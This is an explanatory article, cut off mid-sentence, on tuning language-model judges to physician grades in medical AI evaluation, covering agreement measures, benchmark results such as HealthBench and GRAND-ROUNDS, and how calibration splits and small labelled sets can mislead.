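# Tuning language-model judges to physician preferences with calibration splits, clinician edits and in-context exemplars

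## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to ground one in physician preferences?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of another model. In medicine, researchers and developers use LLM judges to grade the free text that AI systems write, such as answers to patients' questions, diagnostic reasoning and summaries of hospital stays. Grounding a judge in physician preferences means adjusting it to physicians' scores, choices or corrections, then checking it on cases not used in the adjustment.

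Software can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but free text has no answer key, so a grader has to read it. Two sound answers about the same patient may have hardly a phrase in common, and one wrong word ("daily" for "weekly") can make a safe prescription lethal. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that these metrics measure lexical similarity, not medical correctness.

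Physicians are the obvious readers, but their time is scarce. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, describe a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from hospital summaries, or about seven minutes per statement. In another study they review, a physician took around ten minutes to grade one summary and an LLM judge took 22 seconds. Comparing several models multiplies the work. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had a judge grade 3,040 AI-written second opinions on up to eight criteria each, for a total of about 24,000 scores. At one minute per score, a physician would need 400 hours. Most studies that use physicians therefore rely on only a few, often from a single hospital or specialty. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, object that it is then unknown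 whether a different group of physicians would have reached the same result.

### One judging call

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin writes that her knee hurts and asks whether ibuprofen would help. The system under test replies that ibuprofen works well for knee pain, suggests 400 mg three times a day with food, and tells her to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than two weeks. This would be ordinary advice for many patients, but it is dangerous for her because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

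The judge receives all this in one prompt. In Bokov and colleagues' design, the prompt starts with a fixed protocol, the definition of a single criterion, a description of what each score from 0 to 3 means (the "anchors"), and a rule for when the criterion applies. The case and the candidate answer follow, marked off from the instructions so that the judge is less likely to treat text in the answer as a command. For the knee patient, the criterion might be clinical safety, which covers contraindications and drug interactions. An answer scores 0 if it does not meet the criterion, 1 if it has a major deficiency, 2 if it is mostly adequate with a noticeable limitation, and 3 if it fully satisfies a clinician. Here the judge returns a rationale (the answer recommends an anti-inflammatory drug to a patient on warfarin and gives no bleeding warning) and a score of 0. It can also return "not evaluable",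 and a software failure never counts as a 0. The judge scores each criterion in a separate call, so the same answer could score 0 for safety and 3 for clarity.

Other rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) consist of yes-or-no items with points attached. HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses rubrics of this type. For the knee patient, such a rubric might give five points for warning about bleeding, three for offering a safer alternative and two for saying when to see a doctor. The answer above would earn two points out of ten.

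Neither format settles borderline cases. If the answer had ended with advice to ask a pharmacist about other medicines, one physician would accept that as a warning, while another would insist on the word "warfarin". The rubric doesn't cover this case, and an untuned judge decides it for reasons unrelated to either physician's view. Much of what tuning can achieve is to make the judge decide such cases as physicians would.

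A judge can also read two answers and pick the better one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study outside medicine, prints prompts of both types. The scoring prompt asks for a single whole number from 0 to 100. The comparison prompt asks which of two responses is better and discourages ties unless the two are "truly indistinguishable". Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, make the case for comparison in medicine: a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good, while a physician who compares two answers can apply clinical judgement to the question at hand. Their 149 physicians rated pairs on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". (OpenEvidence, the vendor of one of the four systems compared, ran the surveys.)

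However, a pairwise comparison picks a winner even when both answers are dangerous. It also takes more judge calls, since scoring eight systems takes eight calls per question and criterion, while comparing every pair takes 28. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found scoring in 42 of 49 studies and pairwise comparison in seven.

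### What counts as a preference

Researchers use "physician preference" for three acts that carry different information: choosing the answer one likes better, scoring an answer under a rubric, and editing a text until it is acceptable.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians often prefer an answer they have not scored as safer or more accurate. Clinicians on an evaluation platform called MOOVE chose the better of two answers without knowing which model had written which, and scored both from −2 to +2. Across about 5,160 comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes, and no higher on accuracy in 39.0%. Nearly all of these were ties. The chosen answer had the strictly lower score in only 4.0% of votes for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. Clinicians therefore seldom voted against their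 own safety scores, but they often scored the two answers as equally safe or unsafe and chose between them on some other basis. A judge tuned only to such votes would learn what decided them, which in close to half of cases was not a difference in harmlessness.

Edits are harder to interpret, because frequent editing doesn't necessarily mean the text was poor. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) scores an AI-drafted reply to a patient by comparing it with the reply a clinician wrote and counting the content the clinician could keep, would have to delete and would have to add. Under this score, every change counts as a fault in the draft. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on AI-drafted hospital summaries, separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from "personal" ones, which reflect one clinician's style or threshold for including detail. In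 *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited an AI system's notes, many times just to shorten them, and an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care after the edits.

### Where physician judgement enters

Physicians can shape a judge before it grades anything by writing its rubric or editing one that a model drafted. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), for instance, clinicians reworded criteria, added missing ones and marked others as not relevant. This improves the judge's instructions without changing the judge.

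Physicians can also score a calibration set, a group of cases used to adjust the judge until its scores come close to theirs. Bokov and colleagues reserved 110 cases for physician scoring. They used 80 to tune the judge's instructions and kept the other 30 as a held-out test set to check the result. Without a held-out set, a good fit may only show that the instructions suit the cases used to tune them. The judge then graded reports on 190 further cases that no physician had scored.

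Developers can also use the same labels in three other ways. They can put a few graded answers into the prompt as exemplars, a technique called few-shot prompting; Buckley and colleagues tried it with five. They can leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores, for example by adding half a point on a criterion where the judge typically scores half a point below the physicians. They can also fine-tune the judge, which means changing the model's weights by further training on physician labels. *ClinConsensus* (2026) did this with a small open model and then checked it on 82,500 rubric decisions about answers from 11 models that had not appeared in the training data.

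However it is grounded, a judge ends up scoring much like particular physicians. Buckley and colleagues say their fine-tuned judge inherits the scoring habits and biases of its panel, the physicians whose labels trained it, and reproduces that panel's standard whether or not the standard was right. Since physicians differ, a second panel could yield a different judge.

Two scoping reviews from 2026 give an idea of how common these techniques are.

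| Technique | Li, Akhtar and colleagues (49 studies) | Li, Li and colleagues (134 studies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt engineering | 15 | 132 |
| Exemplars in the prompt | 12 | included in prompt engineering |
| Fine-tuning | 11 | 10 |
| Retrieval of reference documents | 8 | 6 |
| Score normalisation | 0 | 8, together with order swaps and other bias checks |

The gap in the top row comes mostly from differing definitions. Li, Li and colleagues count any task instruction, scoring criterion or example in the prompt as prompt engineering, so almost every judge qualifies. In the fine-tuning row, at least one of the 11 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues list, on health communication in Vietnamese, seems to have fine-tuned the model under evaluation and not the judge, and they find only six studies whose judge had any medical specialisation. They also report no studies that used score normalisation,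 but one of their tables lists a three-model jury with normalised scores.

Neither review reports how many judges had been fitted to physician labels. Searching for "calibration" doesn't help find them, because the term is also used for other procedures. Li, Li and colleagues use it for steps that require no physician, such as swapping the order of two answers, and *MedCaseAgent* (2026) uses "paired calibration" for a comparison of judge and clinician scores with no adjustment afterwards. Many studies also had few or no human validators to calibrate against. In the smaller review, 13 of the 49 studies had none, and the other 36 had a median of three.

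### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same score, or scores within a stated margin. Allowing a margin can overstate agreement. Buckley and colleagues count a judge as agreeing with physicians if its score is within one point of theirs on a 0-to-5 diagnostic scale. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a jury of LLM judges came within one point of clinicians on 79% to 93% of ratings, depending on the dimension. On clinical safety, the same jury scored 0.95 points lower than the clinicians on average, a difference that a one-point margin largely hides.

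Agreement can also arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if each grader kept their own overall proportion of passes and fails. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Suppose physicians pass 80 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100. The two agree on 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80, but the judge catches none of the 20 answers that physicians failed. Chance agreement is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates, or 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80. Observed agreement equals chance agreement, so κ is 0. A second judge passes 80 answers. It correctly fails 12 of the 20 bad answers but also fails eight good ones. Agreement rises only to 84%, but chance agreement falls to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, so κ is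 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Real data sets look much like this. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five candidate judges on 6,853 HealthBench items, of which physicians had marked 77% as met. A judge that always answered "met" would have scored 77%, so the paper reported agreement separately for met and not-met items and treated the not-met figure as decisive. In *MedCaseAgent*, an extreme case, the judge and the clinicians passed all 30 items on hallucination. Agreement was therefore 1.00, but κ was undefined because p_e was also 1. Since clinicians found no failures among the 30 items, the result cannot show whether the judge would detect one.

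For scores on a scale, many studies report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the judge's score and the physician's, ignoring direction. It is measured in scale points, so an MAE of 0.3 on a 0–3 scale is easy to picture. Bokov and colleagues, who tuned their judge to minimise MAE, caution that it assumes meaningful distances between the scores and does not fully describe agreement. It also doesn't show whether the errors are many and small or few and large. A judge that scores three answers out of ten one point too low has an MAE of 0.3. So does a judge that matches physicians on nine answers but gives a 3 to the warfarin answer, which they scored 0. The second judge has the better agreement rate, 90% against 70%, even though it gave the dangerous answer the top score.

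*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports all of these measures for two physicians. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a κ of 0.512, and their scores for whole cases differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed with one another at almost the same rate, 74% to 77%, but their κ ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. The two sets of κ values are not strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues used a weighted κ for a five-point scale, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. Still, an agreement rate of about 75% is evidently hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance.

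## How closely do judges agree with physicians before any tuning?

An untuned, or "zero-shot", judge receives the rubric and the answer but no examples graded by physicians. On some tasks, the strongest zero-shot judges agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, but on others they agree less than half as often. Most of these models grade more strictly than physicians, though a model that is too strict on one task can be too lenient on another.

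### HealthBench's check of its own judge

When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had marked criteria as met or not met. It measured agreement by macro-F1, which, like κ, gives little credit to a judge that answers "met" every time. The F1 score for "met" is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of items both graders marked as met, b is the number only the first marked as met, and c is the number only the second did. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". In the earlier example, physicians passed 80 of 100 answers. A judge that passes all 100 has an F1 of 0.89 for passes and 0 for fails, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. The judge that caught 12 of the 20 bad answers and wrongly failed eight good ones has F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.60, so its macro-F1 is 0.75.

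GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples and found similar scores, 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. The judge did about as well as a physician on this measure, but neither did very well. Both scored below the invented judge that got 0.75 while letting eight of 20 bad answers through.

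*JHealthBench-L* reports the reverse order on a smaller sample of 412 items from the same physician-graded data. Judges working in English reached 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.728. Whether the judge scores higher evidently depends on the cases.

GPT-4.1 is still the usual judge for HealthBench. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) kept it for consistency with the original work, and used GPT-5.4 only for HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark whose developers had graded with that model.

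### Strict judges and lenient judges

The five candidate judges in *MAM-AI* differed widely in strictness. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met, while GPT-5 marked only about 58% as met. The table shows how often each judge agreed with physicians on items where the physicians agreed with each other.

| Judge | All items | Items physicians marked met | Items physicians marked not met | Average of met and not met |
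| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "met" (no judge at all) | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% |

The first column of figures ranks the judges in almost the reverse order of how well they catch bad answers. Llama-4 Maverick ranks first even though it misses more than half of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 catches the most unmet criteria and ranks last. Three of the five judges do worse than a rule that marks every criterion "met".

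In the last column, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b tie at 76%, and Maverick falls to 70%. GPT-5 therefore seems to separate good answers from bad ones about as well as gpt-oss-120b does, but with a stricter threshold. This is encouraging for tuning, since adjusting a threshold should be easier than improving a judge's ability to detect differences between answers. The MAM-AI team chose gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of "met" verdicts was only 3.8 points below the physicians', partly because they could run it on their own hardware and repeat the grading at no cost.

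In *ClinConsensus*, which uses Chinese medical cases, the model judge was also stricter than physicians. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Qwen3-8B, an untuned open model with only 8 billion parameters, agreed slightly more closely with the physicians, with an average macro-F1 of 0.777 against 0.759 for GPT-5.1. The developers still made GPT-5.1 their main judge, in part because they preferred scores that err on the low side.

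The judge's instructions may be part of the cause. Under HealthBench's grading prompt, which *JHealthBench-L* reproduces, the judge must mark a criterion with several parts "false" if any part is unmet. A physician may be more forgiving of an answer that gets the main point across. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, offers some evidence for this. It compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant. The two disagreed on 89, and in 50 of these the judge faulted an answer that the physicians had accepted as accurate and safe. The judge considered half of those 50 answers incomplete or not specific enough, for instance about timing.

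Overall agreement in the Mayo study was 93.1%, with a κ of 0.852, far above anything on HealthBench. However, the team had already tuned the judge by refining its prompt on 132 simulated questions that physicians had labelled, and the prompt contained worked examples. The task was also narrower. The judge had approved clinical guidance available and decided whether a question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly.

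### GRAND-ROUNDS: five tasks, eight judges

HealthBench asks for yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. To see how judges cope with scales and longer rubrics, Buckley and colleagues assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a benchmark they released in September 2026. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, drawn mainly from seven published studies. The researchers used five of its tasks to test judges:

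- **NEJM CPCs**: lists of possible diagnoses for difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored them on the Bond scale (0, 2, 3, 4 or 5), where 5 means the list includes the correct diagnosis.
- **BIDMC ER**: diagnoses for real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, also on the Bond scale.
- **NEJM Healer**: consultation notes, on a 10-point rubric for how well the writer explains the reasoning.
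- **Landmark Diagnostic Cases**: diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric that rewards candidate diagnoses, evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.
- **Grey Matters Management Cases**: decisions about care, such as whether to drain fluid from the abdomen of a patient with cirrhosis. Each question has its own rubric.

They left out a sixth task because nearly all its scores were high, which would have made agreement too easy.

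Eight models graded the responses from the rubric alone. If a judge failed to return a score, the researchers filled in the value farthest from the physicians' score, so failures always counted against the judge. A judge counted as agreeing with physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on the Bond scale, or within 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics. The table gives the agreement rate for the three proprietary models, with weighted κ in brackets.

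| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEJM CPCs | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| BIDMC ER | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 88% (0.66) |
| NEJM Healer | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 77% (0.83) |
| Landmark | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 67% (0.92) |
| Grey Matters | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 95% (0.90) |

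Comparisons within a row of this table are safer than comparisons between rows. The one-point margin allowed on the Bond scale is a fifth of its range, twice the margin on the other tasks, so some of the high figures in the first two rows reflect an easier test.

No model matched the physicians' agreement rate on all five tasks. The Landmark row has the widest spread, and average scores explain a good deal of it. Physicians gave these responses 74% of the available points on average, and so did Gemini. GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. With a margin of 10 points, a judge that is typically 15 or more points too low will miss most of the time, even if it puts the responses in exactly the right order. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges outside medicine, illustrates this with a judge that scores 0.3 points below humans throughout: its scores correlate with theirs at 0.95, yet its κ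 is only 0.45. Buckley and colleagues don't report correlations, so it is unclear how much of the Landmark gap a simple shift would close. (PrecepTron, a smaller model they fine-tuned on physician scores, reached 61%.)

On Grey Matters, the best judge reached 84% agreement, against 95% for the physicians, although the κ values are nearly equal. The researchers calculated κ on single questions and the agreement rate on the total for each case. A judge that is slightly off in the same direction on every question can have a good κ and still miss the total, because its errors add up, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

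A single correction for strictness would not work, because the same judge can be stricter than physicians on one task and more lenient on another. Claude gave the NEJM CPC responses 71% of the points where physicians gave 88%, but on the emergency cases it gave 82% where physicians gave 78%. Both tasks use the Bond scale, so the rubric can't explain the change. Gemini was 11 points below physicians on the CPCs and five points above them on NEJM Healer. Good agreement on one task doesn't carry over either. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, equalled GPT-5's 87% on the CPCs but reached only 17% on Grey Matters.

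*JHealthBench-L*, from November 2026, tested five newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B) in nine configurations on 997 items. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off. Qwen scored lower, between 0.820 and 0.825, with reasoning on. Like the earlier models, all nine configurations were stricter than the physicians, by 0.05 to 0.22 on a case score where 1 is full marks. The test used yes-or-no criteria, so it doesn't show whether newer models would do better on something like the Landmark rubric.

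### What physicians' own disagreement puts out of reach

If physicians disagree about an answer, no judge can agree with all of them. Borgohain and Mariathas studied where such disagreement comes from, using 60,896 physician verdicts on HealthBench. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. Exactly two physicians judged almost every case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

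Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the met/not-met labels, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

This last figure, 81.8%, is the unexplained share of the variation in all labels, not just of the disagreement between physicians. The statistical model had no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes differences between answers that physicians agree on, as when one answer tells the patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't. The paper's other figures allow a rough split. Two physicians grading the same case disagree 22% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, half of that rate (0.11) is the variance within cases, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore makes up about 60% of the variation, and most of the rest of the 81.8% comes from differences between the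 answers themselves.

The paper also analyses disagreement between physicians, which depends even more on the individual case. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split, and medical specialty hardly helps. Features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predict a split only slightly better than chance. A few unusual graders don't explain the disagreement either, since removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered its rate by 0.06 percentage points. Learning that some physicians are strict and others lenient would therefore be of little help to a judge.

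Graders disagreed clearly more often when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased. HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. More complete test cases would therefore remove some disagreement, which means fixing the benchmark rather than the judge. The effect is limited, however, because these tags explain only about 3% of the variation.

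Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, because no physician in the data graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI answers are similarly inconsistent, some of their apparent disagreement is chance.

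The limit on a judge's agreement with physicians is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another. Buckley and colleagues instead describe physician agreement as an upper bound on what a judge can achieve, and Borgohain and Mariathas also write of a ceiling. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one of them, so an ideal judge could match both physicians on the 77.5% of cases where they agree and one of the two on the remaining 22.5%. Its agreement rate with individual labels would be about 89%.

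The difference arises because errors by either physician can lower their agreement with each other. Suppose each physician independently departs from a shared standard 12% of the time. They would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of cases, while a judge that always applied the standard would agree with each of them on 88%. This could explain how Claude reaches 91% agreement on the emergency cases when physicians reach 88%.

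The limit also depends on the answers under review. In *ClinConsensus*, the macro-F1 between the two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers, and was lowest for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The hard cases were often plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which limits apply to a drug. An agreement figure measured on older answers may therefore not apply to newer ones.

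### Is a judge that matches this figure as good as a physician?

Studies often compare a judge's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another, and treat a tie as physician-level grading. This test is much too easy when it uses raw agreement. A rule that always outputs "met" would nearly pass, because it agrees with an individual HealthBench physician 77% of the time, and physicians agree with one another 78% of the time.

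Macro-F1 and κ deal with that problem but not with a second one, which is that judges and physicians are often scored against different references. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two sets of physician verdicts had macro-F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898 against adjudicated labels, higher than all nine judge configurations. A further review had settled those labels wherever the two physicians disagreed. The judges' scores against the same labels were all above 0.756, but that figure is the physicians' macro-F1 with one another.

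That comparison in turn favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the adjudicated labels. A fair figure for a physician is probably between 0.756 and 0.898. The judges' range of 0.795 to 0.851 falls inside that interval, so the data don't show whether judges or physicians are better. A third physician who had no part in the adjudication could have provided the missing baseline.

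The two physicians in this example each err on 12% of cases. A judge that matched the shared standard on 79% of cases would equal their rate of agreement with each other, yet it would be wrong on 21% of cases, nearly twice as often as either physician.

GRAND-ROUNDS has the same weakness. It compares each judge with the physicians' reconciled score, or their average if there was no reconciled one, but compares the physicians with one another. A reconciled or averaged score is an easier target than a single colleague's. The physician baseline also covers only responses that at least two physicians scored, which on the Landmark task means 115 of 185. Gemini's apparent tie with the physicians on that task, 68% to 67%, is weak evidence because its κ is 0.80 and theirs is 0.92. The evidence for Claude is stronger on the emergency task, where it is ahead of the physicians on both measures and the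 baseline covers all 719 responses, but Claude still has the easier target.

A judge can also agree with physicians more than they agree with one another simply because it is more consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas discuss a result from MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models, in which a jury of LLM judges had a reliability coefficient of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. They attribute this to the jury's greater consistency rather than better judgement. A consistent judge can still repeatedly misgrade one kind of answer, and an average would not show whether that kind is the unsafe one.

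Two fairer tests compare the judge with individual human graders. *Judge's Verdict* averages the judge's κ with each grader and checks whether the result falls within the normal range for humans. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates the probability that the judge's labels are as good as or better than those of a randomly chosen human annotator. Its standard threshold is 0.5, and it recommends a stricter one where the stakes are high, which would include most of medicine. Both methods can be used when physicians disagree, but they need several physicians to grade the same items, and HealthBench mostly has two per item.

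Agreement can also vary by criterion. Collaco and colleagues cite a study that compared several LLM judges with clinicians on questions from community health workers. The best judge was equivalent to a human on four of 11 criteria.

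## How does a calibration split work, and can it produce better judge instructions?

A calibration split divides physician-labelled cases into one set for adjusting the judge and another for checking it. Developers can use the first set to search for better instructions, by having a program write many versions of part of the prompt and keep the one whose scores come closest to the physicians'. Results so far are mixed. Bokov and colleagues cut their judge's error sharply on two of nine criteria and changed it much less on the other seven. A similar search by Buckley and colleagues made a judge worse at grading decisions about care. Both teams had very few labelled cases.

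### Training, validation and test cases

A full split has three parts. Training cases show where the judge and the physicians differ, and the search for better instructions tries to correct those differences. The developer then uses validation cases to choose which of the finished versions to keep. The reported figure comes from test cases, which are not used to write or choose the instructions.

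The test cases have to be separate from the cases used to choose the instructions, because the version that scores best may have done so partly by luck. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the instructions, and each makes the judge agree with physicians on 80% of answers. With only ten labelled answers, any one version has an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is about 90%. The developer would keep that version and think it flawless, but it would still agree with physicians on only 80% of new answers.

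This is overfitting, where the chosen instructions fit chance features of a few labels. More labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 100 labelled answers, the best of the 20 versions would typically score about 87%. Real versions of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so luck raises the best score less than in this example.

Test cases become validation cases once a team uses their results to make changes, for example by rewriting the instructions after a poor result and testing again on the same cases. The Mayo Clinic team avoided this by refining its prompt on simulated questions and testing it on real exchanges.

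Authors don't always use these names this way. Bokov and colleagues call 30 of their cases "internal validation", but they did not use them to choose instructions, so the cases served as a small test set.

### Why the split must be by patient case

Physicians often score many answers to the same case. For the Landmark task in GRAND-ROUNDS, Buckley and colleagues had 278 scored responses to six cases. If they had divided the responses at random, nearly every case would have had responses on both sides of the split.

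Answers to the same case share its facts, so a search can find instructions that fit that case but not others. Suppose 40 systems answer the woman on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, and 30 of the answers go into the training set. The search finds the instruction "Give 0 if the answer recommends ibuprofen without a bleeding warning." This also works on the ten answers in the test set, so the test result looks excellent. But it doesn't help the judge when a patient who is allergic to penicillin is advised to take amoxicillin. Information about the first patient leaked from the training set into the test set, so the test measured how well the instructions fit her case.

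Both teams therefore split by case. Bokov and colleagues used the identifier of the journal article that described each patient, which kept every opinion, report and rating about that patient on the same side. Splitting by case tests whether a judge performs well on new patients, but if the same physicians and AI systems appear on both sides, it doesn't test whether the judge would match different physicians or perform well on answers from different systems.

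Leakage can also come with a ready-made data set. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark on maternal and child health that includes 6,853 physician-labelled items for checking a judge. The items come from 872 HealthBench prompts that also appear in one of the benchmark's own test tracks, and the developers warn users about the overlap. How much it matters depends on what users do with the items. *MAM-AI* used them to choose among five judges, which leaves little room for overfitting. A search that tested hundreds of rewrites of the judge's instructions on the same prompts could fit them much more closely.

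### How much can a small test set show?

If a judge agrees with physicians on 80 of 100 independent answers, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 71% to 87%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many answers. With 320 agreements in 400 answers, the interval runs from 76% to 84%.

Small differences between two versions of the instructions are just as uncertain. Suppose the new version scores 84 and the old one 80 on the same 100 answers. If they gave different verdicts on 12 answers, the new version was right on eight of these and the old one on four. Even if the two versions were equally accurate, 12 disagreements would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time.

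These figures assume independent answers, and answers to the same case are not independent. A judge that misunderstands a case is likely to misgrade many of the answers to it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per case, and ρ measures how similar the judge's errors are within a case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten answers to each of ten cases and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 100 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval widens to 64–90%.

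Adding answers to the same few cases therefore helps less and less. Buckley and colleagues tested judges on 258 sets of management answers to only three patient cases, or about 86 sets per case. At the same illustrative ρ of 0.2, these would be worth about 14 independent sets. The study's confidence intervals don't account for this, because the researchers resampled responses rather than cases. The intervals show how much the result might vary with other responses to the same three cases, which is less than it might vary with other cases.

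*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, compared a judge with clinicians on seven measures, using 200 items for each. The judge's κ ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It was lowest on shared decision-making, where the interval was 0.62 to 0.76. The clinicians' κ with one another on that measure was 0.77, so even with 200 items it is unclear whether the judge trails them by a little or a lot.

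### Why the set needs bad answers

A labelled set with few bad answers can't show whether a judge would detect them. A sample of 100 *MAM-AI* items would contain about 23 that physicians marked as not met, and only those 23 test whether the judge detects failures. If it detected 16 of them, its detection rate would be 70%, with an interval of 49% to 84%.

A shortage of bad answers in a training set can lead a search to pick a worse judge. Suppose physicians give 90 answers a 3 and the other ten a 0. A judge that always gives a 3 has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.30. Another judge gives all ten bad answers a 0 but scores half of the good ones a point too low, so its MAE is 0.45. A search that minimises MAE would choose the first judge, even though it approves every answer.

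Buckley and colleagues saw a version of this when they fine-tuned a judge on consultation notes. Their standard method repeated training examples from the rarer score ranges until low, middle and high scores were about equally common. Without this step, weighted κ fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge drifted towards the most common scores, but the agreement rate only fell from 79% to 77%. The researchers repeated the examples in a score range at most five times so that a handful of them couldn't dominate the training. Repetition can't help if a kind of failure is missing from the training examples altogether.

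They advise other teams to start with 50 to 100 scored responses and to include weak models, strong models and, where relevant, human writers. Qiao and colleagues instead sampled by outcome, drawing both successes and failures on each measure. If failures are more common in such a sample than in ordinary use, the overall agreement rate and κ won't apply to ordinary use, so separate agreement rates for good and bad answers are more informative.

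### AI Consilium's search for instructions

AI Consilium, a benchmark by Bokov and colleagues, is a detailed example of a search with a calibration split. It uses 300 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, AI models playing different specialists write separate opinions and then agree on a joint report. The team set aside 110 cases for ratings by six physicians (80 for training and 30 for validation) and kept the other 190 for comparing AI models. The physicians didn't know which system or prompt had produced each text.

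The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its general protocol, the definitions of the criteria and the descriptions of each score stayed fixed. The search could change only one instruction per criterion, of at most 800 characters. Eight criteria covered the quality of the text and a ninth covered the choice of specialists. The search ran separately for each criterion, so a gain on one could not make up for a loss on another.

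For criterion k, the search looked for the instruction g with the lowest value of

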